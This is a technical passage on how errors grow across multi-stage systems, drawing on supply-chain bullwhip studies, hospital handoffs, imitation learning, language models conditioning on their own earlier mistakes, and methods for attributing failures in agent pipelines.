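Variation in a message can grow as the message is passed along. In a supply chain, a shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Orders often vary more than the sales they respond to, and the variation increases at each step. This is called the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that Procter & Gamble found distributors' orders for nappies fluctuated more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders varied more than customer demand, and the printer division's own orders for integrated circuits varied even more.

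(People in the trade call the factory "upstream", because the goods start there. The orders start with the shop, so in the terms used for pipelines so far, the shop is the first stage.)

Lee and his colleagues begin with an ideal case. The shop doesn't use past sales to forecast, the supplier always has enough stock and takes a fixed time to deliver, placing an order costs nothing extra, and prices never change. The shop's best policy is to order exactly what it sold in the previous period, so its orders vary just as much as its sales. Dropping any one of these conditions gives a rational shop a reason to vary its orders more than its sales vary.

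The first reason is forecasting. Let sales in period t be

D(t) = d + ρ·D(t−1) + u(t)

where d is a constant, u is random variation and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that carries over into the next period. Suppose average sales are 100 a week, ρ is 0.5, and each order has to provide for the next three weeks. After an average week, sales jump to 120. The shop now expects 110, 105 and 102.5 for the next three weeks, which is 17.5 more than usual in total. It orders 120 to replace what it sold and 17.5 to prepare for the higher demand. Sales rose by 20 above average, but the order rose by 37.5.

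If v is the number of periods between ordering and delivery, the result of Lee and colleagues gives the variance of the orders divided by the variance of the sales as

1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2))/(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.75 when delivery is immediate and 2.64 with a delay of two periods, as in the example. Longer delays bring it closer to 3. The wholesaler then forecasts from orders that already reflect the shop's forecast, so the swing grows again. The model assumes that the shop can return surplus stock for free, which few real shops can do.

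The other three reasons don't involve forecasts:

- Placing an order has a fixed cost, so a shop that sells exactly 10 boxes a week may order 40 every fourth week. Sales don't vary at all, but the supplier sees 40, 0, 0, 0.
- In a shortage, buyers ask for more than they need. If a factory divides 80 units in proportion to orders, two shops that each order 50 get 40 each. A shop that orders 100 instead gets 53. The factory sees demand for 150 units when the real need is 100.
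- When prices change, buyers stock up during a promotion and order little afterwards.

A message such as "send 138" mixes what the shop sold with what it decided to do about it, and the supplier can't separate the two. Lee and his colleagues therefore recommend sharing sales and stock data along the chain. The same problem occurs when a pipeline stage passes on a recommendation without the observation behind it. But the rationing example depends on buyers competing for scarce goods, so it applies only to components that compete for something, such as a shared computing budget.

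### The beer game

Researchers study the bullwhip effect with the beer game, in which four players run the shop, the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order. Unsold beer costs money, and unfilled orders cost more. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, and only the player running the shop sees what customers buy.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players in total. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. This single small change caused large swings in orders, which peaked at an average of 15 cases a week for the shops, 19 for the wholesalers, 27 for the distributors and 32 for the factories. The teams' average costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule.

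Sterman argued that the swings arose because players largely ignored the beer they had already ordered. A player who is 12 cases short orders 12. If delivery takes three weeks, the shelf is still 12 cases short in the second week. A player who forgets the first order sends another for 12, and then a third, so 36 cases arrive. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer on its way. A player who does this orders 12, then 8, then about 5, which is roughly twice the beer needed. A writing stage that reacts to comments on an earlier draft produces swings for the same reason.

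Lee and colleagues agreed that players forget about beer that is still on its way, but offered a second explanation. Players didn't know how customers would behave, so it was sensible to treat a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. Forecasting this way amplifies orders even when players keep track of the beer they are waiting for.

Telling players in advance how demand behaves separates the two explanations. If everyone knows that customer demand varies at random around a fixed average, there is nothing to forecast, and players can avoid amplification by passing on each order unchanged. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2003) studied people in such a supply chain and found that orders still swung more widely closer to the factory. In that setting, the channel makes mistakes more harmful but doesn't make them unavoidable.

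### What shared data can fix

Sharing customer sales with everyone should help, but theory doesn't promise a complete cure. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) considered companies that estimate average demand from the last p weeks and wait L weeks for delivery. The variance of orders then grows at each step by a factor of at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

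With p = 5 and L = 2, the factor is 2.12. If each of the four companies sees only the orders it receives, the factors multiply to about 20. If all four use the shop's sales figures, the delays add up to eight weeks instead, and the formula with L = 8 gives about 9. Shared data stops each company from forecasting another's forecast, but every company still reacts to random variation in sales over a long delay.

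*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, which repeats human experiments with language models, reports that sharing stock levels reduced the swings in people's orders but did not end them. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also repeated the test with language models, and compared their results with two recent replications with people. Weekly customer demand was a random number from 0 to 8, with a variance of 6.7. For each setup, 32 teams of models played for 20 weeks. The table shows the median variance of the orders.

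| Players | Stock levels hidden | Stock levels shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 0.018 |
| People, UTD | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| People, UW–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models use shared information more consistently than people. The medians suggest a smaller difference. Sharing lowered the median by 14% both for GPT-5 and for the people at UTD, but the people's results varied so much that their drop could be due to chance. A few human teams ordered absurd amounts, which pushed the average variance at UTD above 8,000 while the median stayed near 20. The models never placed such orders, which is a clearer advantage than their response to shared data.

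### Playing the beer game without people

The language models in this experiment also produced the bullwhip effect, although they knew how demand behaved. Like Sterman's players, they gave too little weight to beer that was already on its way. A simple formula that tracked recent demand, used in the same chain, showed no statistically significant amplification, which again suggests that the players caused the effect, not the channel. So the bias Sterman found in people doesn't depend on human memory or anxiety. The models may have learned it from human-written text, or it may be an easy mistake for anything that decides one week at a time.

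Jiang and colleagues also replaced one of four weaker models with a stronger one. At the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, the stronger model lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain. In the shop, where orders come directly from customers, it helped a little. Four strong models did better than four weak ones, and costs were lowest when the strong models also shared stock data.

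The researchers describe the models as self-interested, but the rules gave each player the goal of minimising its own costs, so the result reflects that goal more than the models themselves. It is still a useful warning for pipelines, because developers often tune a stage on its own score, and a stage that gets better at reacting to a distorted input can make the final output worse.

Language models did much better than people in a second experiment. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students from 12 university classes, under the same rules. Without any special setup, a team of GPT-5 mini models had 33% lower costs than the students, and a team of the small model Qwen-3 4B had 77% lower costs. The best arrangement cut costs by up to 80%. The 33% and 77% figures can't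 share one baseline, because the average costs the study reports for these models imply average student costs of about 5,900 and 6,900 respectively. Since the beer game and its jump from four cases to eight appear in many textbooks, the models' training data may have included both.

*AIM-Bench* (2025), which tested language models as stock managers, reported less encouraging results. It described the models' attempts to overcome the bullwhip effect as "disappointing", including attempts by models that had avoided a human bias on a simpler ordering problem.

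More information didn't always help in the experiment by Long and colleagues. When an orchestrator told every player the current week's customer demand, costs fell by between 7% and 38% for all four models they report. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, costs fell by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Information about stock levels and outstanding orders was of little use and often made the swings larger, which conflicts with the results of Jiang and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and demand, and Long and colleagues mostly measured costs while Jiang and colleagues compared the variance of orders, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

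A more specific message may work better than raw data. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), players also told one another how their orders would change, for instance "if demand increases by 10%, increase order by 15 units". Costs were $4,251, compared with $7,300 when the same models used a standard protocol for messages between agents. The added information removes some of the ambiguity of a plain order, because the supplier learns how the buyer reacts as well as what the buyer wants this week.

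### The same game, played thirty times

An average cost can hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues had teams of Qwen-3 4B play the same game 30 times. The average cost was 1,585, but the worst run cost 2,847. The researchers also compared each player's orders for the same week across all the runs. The shop's orders hardly varied, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock on which later orders depend.

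They call this the agent bullwhip, and they separate it from the ordinary kind by splitting the variance of an order q into two parts, where D stands for the whole course of customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first part of the variance is how much the average order changes with demand, and the second is how much orders vary when demand is the same. Suppose a factory's orders average 4 when demand is low and 8 when it is high, and low and high demand are equally likely. The first part is then 4. If orders for the same demand have a variance of 9, the total is 13, and keeping the average order the same at both levels of demand would remove less than a third of it. When customers bought exactly four cases every week, the first part was zero, but Long and colleagues found that orders still varied widely between runs, most of all near the factory.

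The differences between runs stayed large even when the researchers had each player choose its order by a majority of 10, and then of 100, sampled answers. Voting can't correct a model that usually overreacts to a shortage. It may also leave small differences between runs, and once one order differs, the players face different situations in later votes. MAKER's runs could diverge this way only after an error, because each move had one correct answer.

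A fixed budget for each player did cut costs, by 25% to 41% for three of the models and by 3% for Qwen, which had been the best to begin with. The budget prevented panic orders without giving players any new information about customers, much as a smaller correction steadies any loop with a delay.

### Handoffs in hospitals

Patients can be harmed when a doctor ending a shift forgets to tell the next doctor something. The I-PASS programme gave doctors in training a fixed order for these handoffs: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The last step is feedback, because the incoming doctor repeats the main points and the outgoing doctor can immediately correct them.

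Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a handoff programme in nine children's hospitals, comparing 10,740 admissions from before and after its introduction (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*).

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

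Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient, perhaps because the fixed order saved as much time as the repetition took.

Every hospital adopted the programme, so there was no control group. The hospitals might have improved over those months for other reasons, and doctors may take more care when researchers are watching. Two details count against these explanations. The physicians who classified the incidents didn't know which came from before the change, and unpreventable harm stayed almost the same, as one would expect if patients were about equally ill in both periods. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

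The programme also included workshops, role play, observation of real handoffs and a promotional campaign, so the study can't show how much the repetition contributed. Part of the benefit probably came from helping tired people remember what to say. Software doesn't need that help, because a required form can enforce the same list. The repetition is more likely to carry over to software, because it shows the sender what the receiver understood, which the sender can't otherwise find out. But a language model can repeat a summary word for word and still use it incorrectly later, so asking what the next stage will do with the information tests more than asking for a restatement.

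### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback helped in these experiments, but it can also make performance worse. For *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) collected 607 measured effects of telling people how they had done. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in over a third of cases.

Chance alone can't explain so many losses, though small studies sometimes show one by chance. The effects came from 23,663 observations, about 39 for each. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, and each study compared two groups of about 20 people, the measured effect would have a standard error of about 0.32 and would fall below zero in roughly 10% of the studies. Kluger and DeNisi also ruled out sampling error and found that it made little difference whether the feedback was positive or negative.

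They explain the losses by what feedback makes people think about. Feedback helps when it directs attention to the task, for instance by showing the correct answer or how a result has changed since the last attempt. It helps less, or does harm, when it directs attention to the person, and praise can do this as easily as criticism because both make people think about how they look instead of what to do next.

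This explanation depends on people's concern for themselves, so a designer can't use the figure of one third to estimate how often feedback will harm a pipeline of language models. The advice to keep feedback on the task still applies, since a precise objection also gives a language model less reason to change correct work.

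## How learned components break the simple models

The formulas for chains, checks and loops treat each stage's error rate as fixed. That is roughly right for a component with a specification. A program that calculates growth rates, for example, divides 69 by 60 as reliably as 63 by 60. But a learned component works best on inputs like its training data, and an upstream error can give it an input unlike anything in that data.

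### One mistake leads to unfamiliar inputs

The theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a policy learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the road. If the car drifts to the edge, the policy must act in a situation that the recordings don't cover. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and may take the car further off course.

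*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs in a share ε of the situations met by the expert it imitates, and each step can cost at most 1, the policy's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because a mistake at step t can spoil all T − t steps after it. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is about ε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2.

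They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which one can calculate the number of mistakes exactly. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of wrong items is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

This is the row of relays from earlier in another form: adding up the chance of a wrong bit at each of T relays gives the same formula. With ε = 0.1%, the numbers are:

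| Length | Wrong items if every input were correct | Wrong items in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

Going from 10 items to 100 multiplies the mistakes by 87, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Beyond 100 items, growth slows because a relay is never wrong more than half the time.

This changes how much goes wrong in runs that contain mistakes, but not the chance of a run without any, which is 37% for 1,000 items, as the product rule predicts. The difference doesn't matter if a single error ruins the result, but it matters a lot for a car, or for an agent whose work is useful even when parts of it are wrong.

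### Training on the situations a policy reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action.
3. A new policy learns from all the examples collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the version that does best in validation becomes the final policy.

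In pipeline terms, this is feedback across runs. It reduces the bound on the extra cost from T²ε to about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the bound drops from 10 to 0.5.

If nobody can undo a wrong action, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two values of ε may also differ, because a policy trained with DAgger has to handle a wider range of situations than the expert encounters.

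Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, using a simple controller that learned from a human player's steering. Training on more of the player's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the planner's play often got stuck right in front of obstacles. With DAgger, the policy also got stuck during training, so it learned how to get free.

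The third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is the closest to a pipeline. A model that classified each letter separately got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised accuracy to 83.6% when the model was trained only on correct previous letters, and to 85.5% when DAgger trained it on its own predictions. Training on correct letters gave less than half the gain that DAgger did. Errors did limited damage in both cases because the model still had the image of each letter.

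### When copying the expert is enough

DAgger requires an expert throughout training, which can be expensive. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone often avoids the quadratic growth too. The older analysis combined two worst cases. In one, the policy's mistakes are concentrated in rare runs, so the recordings hardly ever reveal them. In the other, mistakes are spread over many runs and each spoils the rest of its run. When one model makes all the decisions, the two cases can't both fully apply, because recordings soon reveal mistakes that occur in many runs.

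The proof is therefore based on whole runs instead of individual steps. Let ρ be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they face the same situations, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. A run without disagreement adds no loss, and a run with one adds at most T, so the expected loss is at most ρT.

A simplified version of the argument puts a limit on ρ. Suppose training chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own, and keeps one that matches all n recordings. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a share ρ of runs matches all n with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is less than e^(−ρn). So with 95% probability, the chosen policy has a ρ below ln(20N)/n. For 1,000 candidates and 100 recordings, that is 9.9%. This limit doesn't depend on the length of a run, so the bound on the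 loss grows only in proportion to T.

This works only if the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task. If each of ten steps has its own model with 1,000 candidates, there are 10^30 combinations, which raises the limit on ρ to 72%. Bringing it back to 9.9% takes about seven times as many recordings. Because the number of recordings needed now also grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and a method like DAgger can help again. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical imitation learning uses the same model at every step. An agent that calls one model repeatedly does too, but a pipeline of separately trained stages is closer to having a different model at each step.

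Log loss, the standard loss for training language models, penalises a model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. When policies were trained with it on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the reward lost did not grow with the length of the task.

The linear result assumes that the model can copy the expert exactly. The simple controller in the racing game probably couldn't, which may be why extra laps did not help it. The result also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the number of recordings needed to keep the total loss to a fixed amount can again grow with the square of the length.

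Counting disagreements is also of little use when an action is a quantity such as a steering angle, because a copy will almost never match it exactly. If every run contains a disagreement, ρ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The outcome then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose each step adds 1 centimetre to a car's distance from its proper path. If the policy's steering also removes a tenth of the existing deviation at each step, the distance levels off at 10 centimetres. If it increases the deviation by a tenth instead, the car is more than 11 metres off after 50 steps. When the expert never strays, the recordings contain no examples of steering back, so they may not determine whether a policy learns to reduce deviations or increase them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) analyses control problems designed to be hard for an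 imitator in this setting. The robot in Foster and colleagues' test also had continuous actions, though, so the loss doesn't always grow faster than the length of the task.

### Past mistakes in the context

A language model that works in several turns receives its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones, as part of its input. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of this with a version of their adding task in which the words arrive one at a time. After each word, the model gives the new running total without writing out any reasoning.

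In tests of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all except the smallest of each family got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would imply an accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

This decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, setting the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

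Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a series of wrong sums another wrong sum is more probable.

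Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained only correct answers, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history grew.

Suppose a model errs in 1% of turns while its history has no mistakes and in 5% once the history contains one. In 100 turns it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, instead of the 1 it would make at a constant 1%. As in imitation learning, all the extra mistakes come after the first one.

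Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other remedies did less:

- Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.
- Asking models to check the previous total before each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled up the context sooner. The reasoning Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
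- Showing the model only the last few turns helped considerably. This is possible here because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, as the position on the pegs does in the Towers of Hanoi.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning helps. Reinforcement learning rewards success instead of a probable continuation, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. If models avoid the problem by ignoring what they wrote before, they may do worse on tasks where they have to build on it. The adding task does not require this, because all the words are still in the context and a model can recalculate the total from the beginning.

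To find out whether the effect also occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that mistakes caused by earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These figures are rough because an agent may instead repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, and reading the record can't rule this out.

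The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so a designer who uses a newer one should test it. The designer can easily repeat the test by giving the model the same task after a correct history and after one with planted mistakes, then comparing the results.

### Better parts, worse wholes

In ordinary software, correcting a component should never make the whole system less correct. Kästner and colleagues explain that a correction may expose a bug elsewhere, but that bug was already there. But even components that have specifications can interfere with each other. In one of their examples, a blog has one plug-in that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it destroys the tag.

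A learned component can also adapt to the mistakes of an earlier stage, so that improving the earlier stage makes the final result worse. Suppose the extraction stage always misses one category of costs and reports totals that are 10% too low. A later model trained on its output learns to divide by 0.9. When true costs are 60, the extraction stage reports 54 and the later model correctly produces 60. If a better extraction stage then reports totals that are only 2% too low, it passes on 58.8, and the later model, still dividing by 0.9, produces 65.3. The final error rises from zero to 9% even though the extraction error fell from 10% to 2%.

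Retraining the later model would solve this. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a harder problem in *Fixes That Fail*. In what they call a self-defeating improvement, an earlier model gets better on its own test, but a later model gets worse even after retraining. They divide the later model's avoidable error into three parts.

| Part | What it measures | How a better earlier model can increase it |
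|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | How far the best possible use of the earlier model's output falls short of the best possible result | The new output omits something the later model needs |
| Approximation error | How far the best model of the chosen type falls short of that best possible use | The new output requires a more complex type of model |
| Estimation error | How far the trained model falls short of the best of its type | The new output takes more training examples to learn from |

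If the three parts are 3%, 1% and 1%, and an upgrade lowers the first to 2% but raises the second to 3%, the total goes up from 5% to 6%.

Upstream error can easily increase in the reporting chain. Suppose the old extraction stage gets 88% of figures right, leaves 10% blank because it can't read them, and gets 2% wrong. A person fills in the blanks, so 98% of the figures end up right. A new extraction stage leaves no blanks and gets 93% right. It scores 5 percentage points higher on a test that counts a blank as a mistake, but the final table is 5 points less accurate. Retraining later stages won't easily help, because nothing marks the doubtful figures any more.

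When two models feed a third, an update to one of them can make it more accurate but also more like the other, so the third model loses information that only the earlier version provided. This is the same problem of correlated errors, but in a system without a checker.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. Its first model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the two pictures. An object's distance is a constant divided by its disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If each estimate is one pixel too low, the near object is placed 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres.

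The researchers trained one version of this model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The test measured disparity, so the second version scored better, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

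| Detector | First version | "Improved" version | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The drops of about one point for cars could come from variation between training runs, but another plausible cause is that the new version was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The average error fell because the test gave weight to distances that mattered less for detecting cars.

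The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because that test counted only people within 20 metres, where the input had improved. Wu and colleagues think that the new version's noisier images of distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new version did better than the old one with both detectors, scoring 34.2 against 30.5 with Point-RCNN and 46.1 against 44.1 with the other. But Point-RCNN had already scored 34.4 with the old version and all the pedestrians, so making both changes did not improve its score.

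The last column shows that better input can help a great deal, since every detector scored far higher with true disparities. An improvement is risky when it makes some outputs better and others worse, and a single average hides this.

### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed a way to test the effect of improving a component before anyone builds the improvement. They used the captioning system whose caption put a blender on top of a cake. Online workers corrected one component's output by hand, and the remaining components ran on the corrected version. Workers also separately rated the captions to show whether they had improved.

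The detector wrongly listed a computer in one picture of a teddy bear, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." The workers removed "computer" and confirmed the other words, including "glasses" and "wearing". The new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, although the picture contained no person. The language model, which has no access to the picture, had learned that a teddy bear wearing glasses is unlikely, so it added a person.

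Over 1,000 pictures, most corrections helped:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting activities brought no gain, and the small losses could be chance. The language model often couldn't make sensible use of the correct information, and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the ranker, but the experiment showed the opposite.

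The figure for the language model probably understates what a better one could achieve, because workers could delete its bad sentences but not write good ones. Nushi and colleagues also left the other components unchanged, and retraining them might have prevented some of the failures. The experiment still represents well a system in which one component has just been updated.

### Updates, training data and failed attempts

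Tests of single components would have missed all of these losses, so a designer should test the whole chain after every update, including an outside provider's update to a model. The most informative test runs the old and new chains on the same inputs. Suppose that of 500 filings, the new chain gets 20 right that the old one got wrong, and 35 wrong that the old one got right. The success rate has dropped by only 3 percentage points, but if the two chains were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 6% of the time. The designer can then look for the cause in the 35 new failures. Before making a planned update, the designer can correct outputs by hand to estimate whether it would be worthwhile. The most expensive set of corrections in the captioning study cost $1,850.

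A later stage should be trained on the actual output of the stage before it, since that is the kind of input it will receive. This output should come from documents the earlier stage was not trained on, because it will make unusually few mistakes on its training documents. The examples should also pair wrong inputs with the right response, as DAgger's do, even if that response is to flag the input as possibly wrong.

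Training a stage on its predecessor's real outputs has a drawback, though. The later model in the example learned to divide by 0.9 this way, and the more closely a stage adapts to its predecessor, the more a change to that predecessor can harm its performance. The designer can retrain the stage after each change, train it from the start on the outputs of several versions of the predecessor, or train the stages jointly.

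The self-conditioning experiment suggests keeping failed attempts out of a model's context. Many rework loops add each rejected draft and the objection to it to one long conversation. The chain can instead restart the stage with its original input and a short note such as "check this year's costs against the filing". Without the note, the stage might misread the same figure again. The benefit of restarting this way is uncertain, because Sinha and colleagues did not tell the models which of the planted answers were wrong, and a mistake may do less harm when a clear objection follows it. The chain can still save the rejected drafts for its developers in a log that the stage doesn't read.

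## Training components on the results of later stages

DAgger improves a policy by having an expert label every situation with the right action. Developers of most pipelines get far less information. They learn that a finished report was wrong, perhaps weeks later, and have to work out which stage to change.

### Finding the responsible stage by substitution

One test is to replace a stage's output with a correct one, rerun the stages after it, and see whether the final result changes. In the reporting chain, a developer would replace the 69 with 63. If the report is then correct, the extraction stage caused the error.

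This test works when only one stage went wrong. Suppose the writing stage also swapped revenue and costs in the headline. Either mistake alone spoils the report, so correcting only one leaves it wrong, and neither stage gets any blame. If instead the chain has a reviewer who had the filing and should have caught the 69 but didn't, correcting either the extraction or the review saves the report, so each gets the full blame, 200% in total.

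The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles both cases. It averages what correcting each stage contributes over every possible order of corrections. Each of the two stages gets half the blame, and *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) describes the same even split for two faults that are each sufficient. However, the split doesn't show the developer that the swapped headline requires fixing both stages, while the careless reviewer requires fixing only one. The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten stages allow 1,024 combinations of corrected and uncorrected outputs.

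On average, interactions may matter less than these examples suggest. In the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, correcting each of the three components separately produced gains that add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together. But an average can hide interactions in single cases, and Nushi and colleagues point out that two entangled components may show no gain until both are corrected.

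Often nobody has a correct output to substitute. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead has the agent repeat the step and measures how often the run still fails. But everything after the repeated step runs again too, which makes it harder to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose an agent looks up an order, wrongly decides on a refund and issues it. Restarting from the lookup will often prevent the refund, but only because the agent makes the decision again. Repeating just the last step changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

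Shah tested the method on artificial runs with known causes. One run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. The run then fails 9% of the time if both steps are repeated, 30% if one keeps its original mistake, and always if both do. Averaged over the two orders in which the original mistakes can be restored, each step accounts for half of (30 − 9) + (100 − 30), or 45.5 percentage points. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45. Judging the steps one at a time gives 91 points for the first and 70 for the second, although the two mistakes together raise the failure rate by only 91 points. The method needs tools that can safely run again, so it can't be used with a tool that issues real refunds.

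### Asking a model to read the log

Reading the log of a failed run takes less computation than rerunning it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the cause of a failure from the log. It introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 126 of them, software assembled a team of agents for a single question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a carefully designed system whose logs have up to 130 steps.

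Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, assuming that every later step would go right. The earlier of two independent mistakes therefore gets all the blame. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

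GPT-4o either read the whole log at once or went through it step by step until it saw a mistake. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log, and found the right step 14.2% of the time when it went step by step. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

Results have improved a great deal since. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first turns the log into a graph that shows which steps reused faulty work from earlier ones. A second agent then follows these links backwards as long as the log confirms that the error came from the earlier step. The table compares results obtained without access to the correct answer.

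| Method | Step, assembled teams | Agent, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, graph | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

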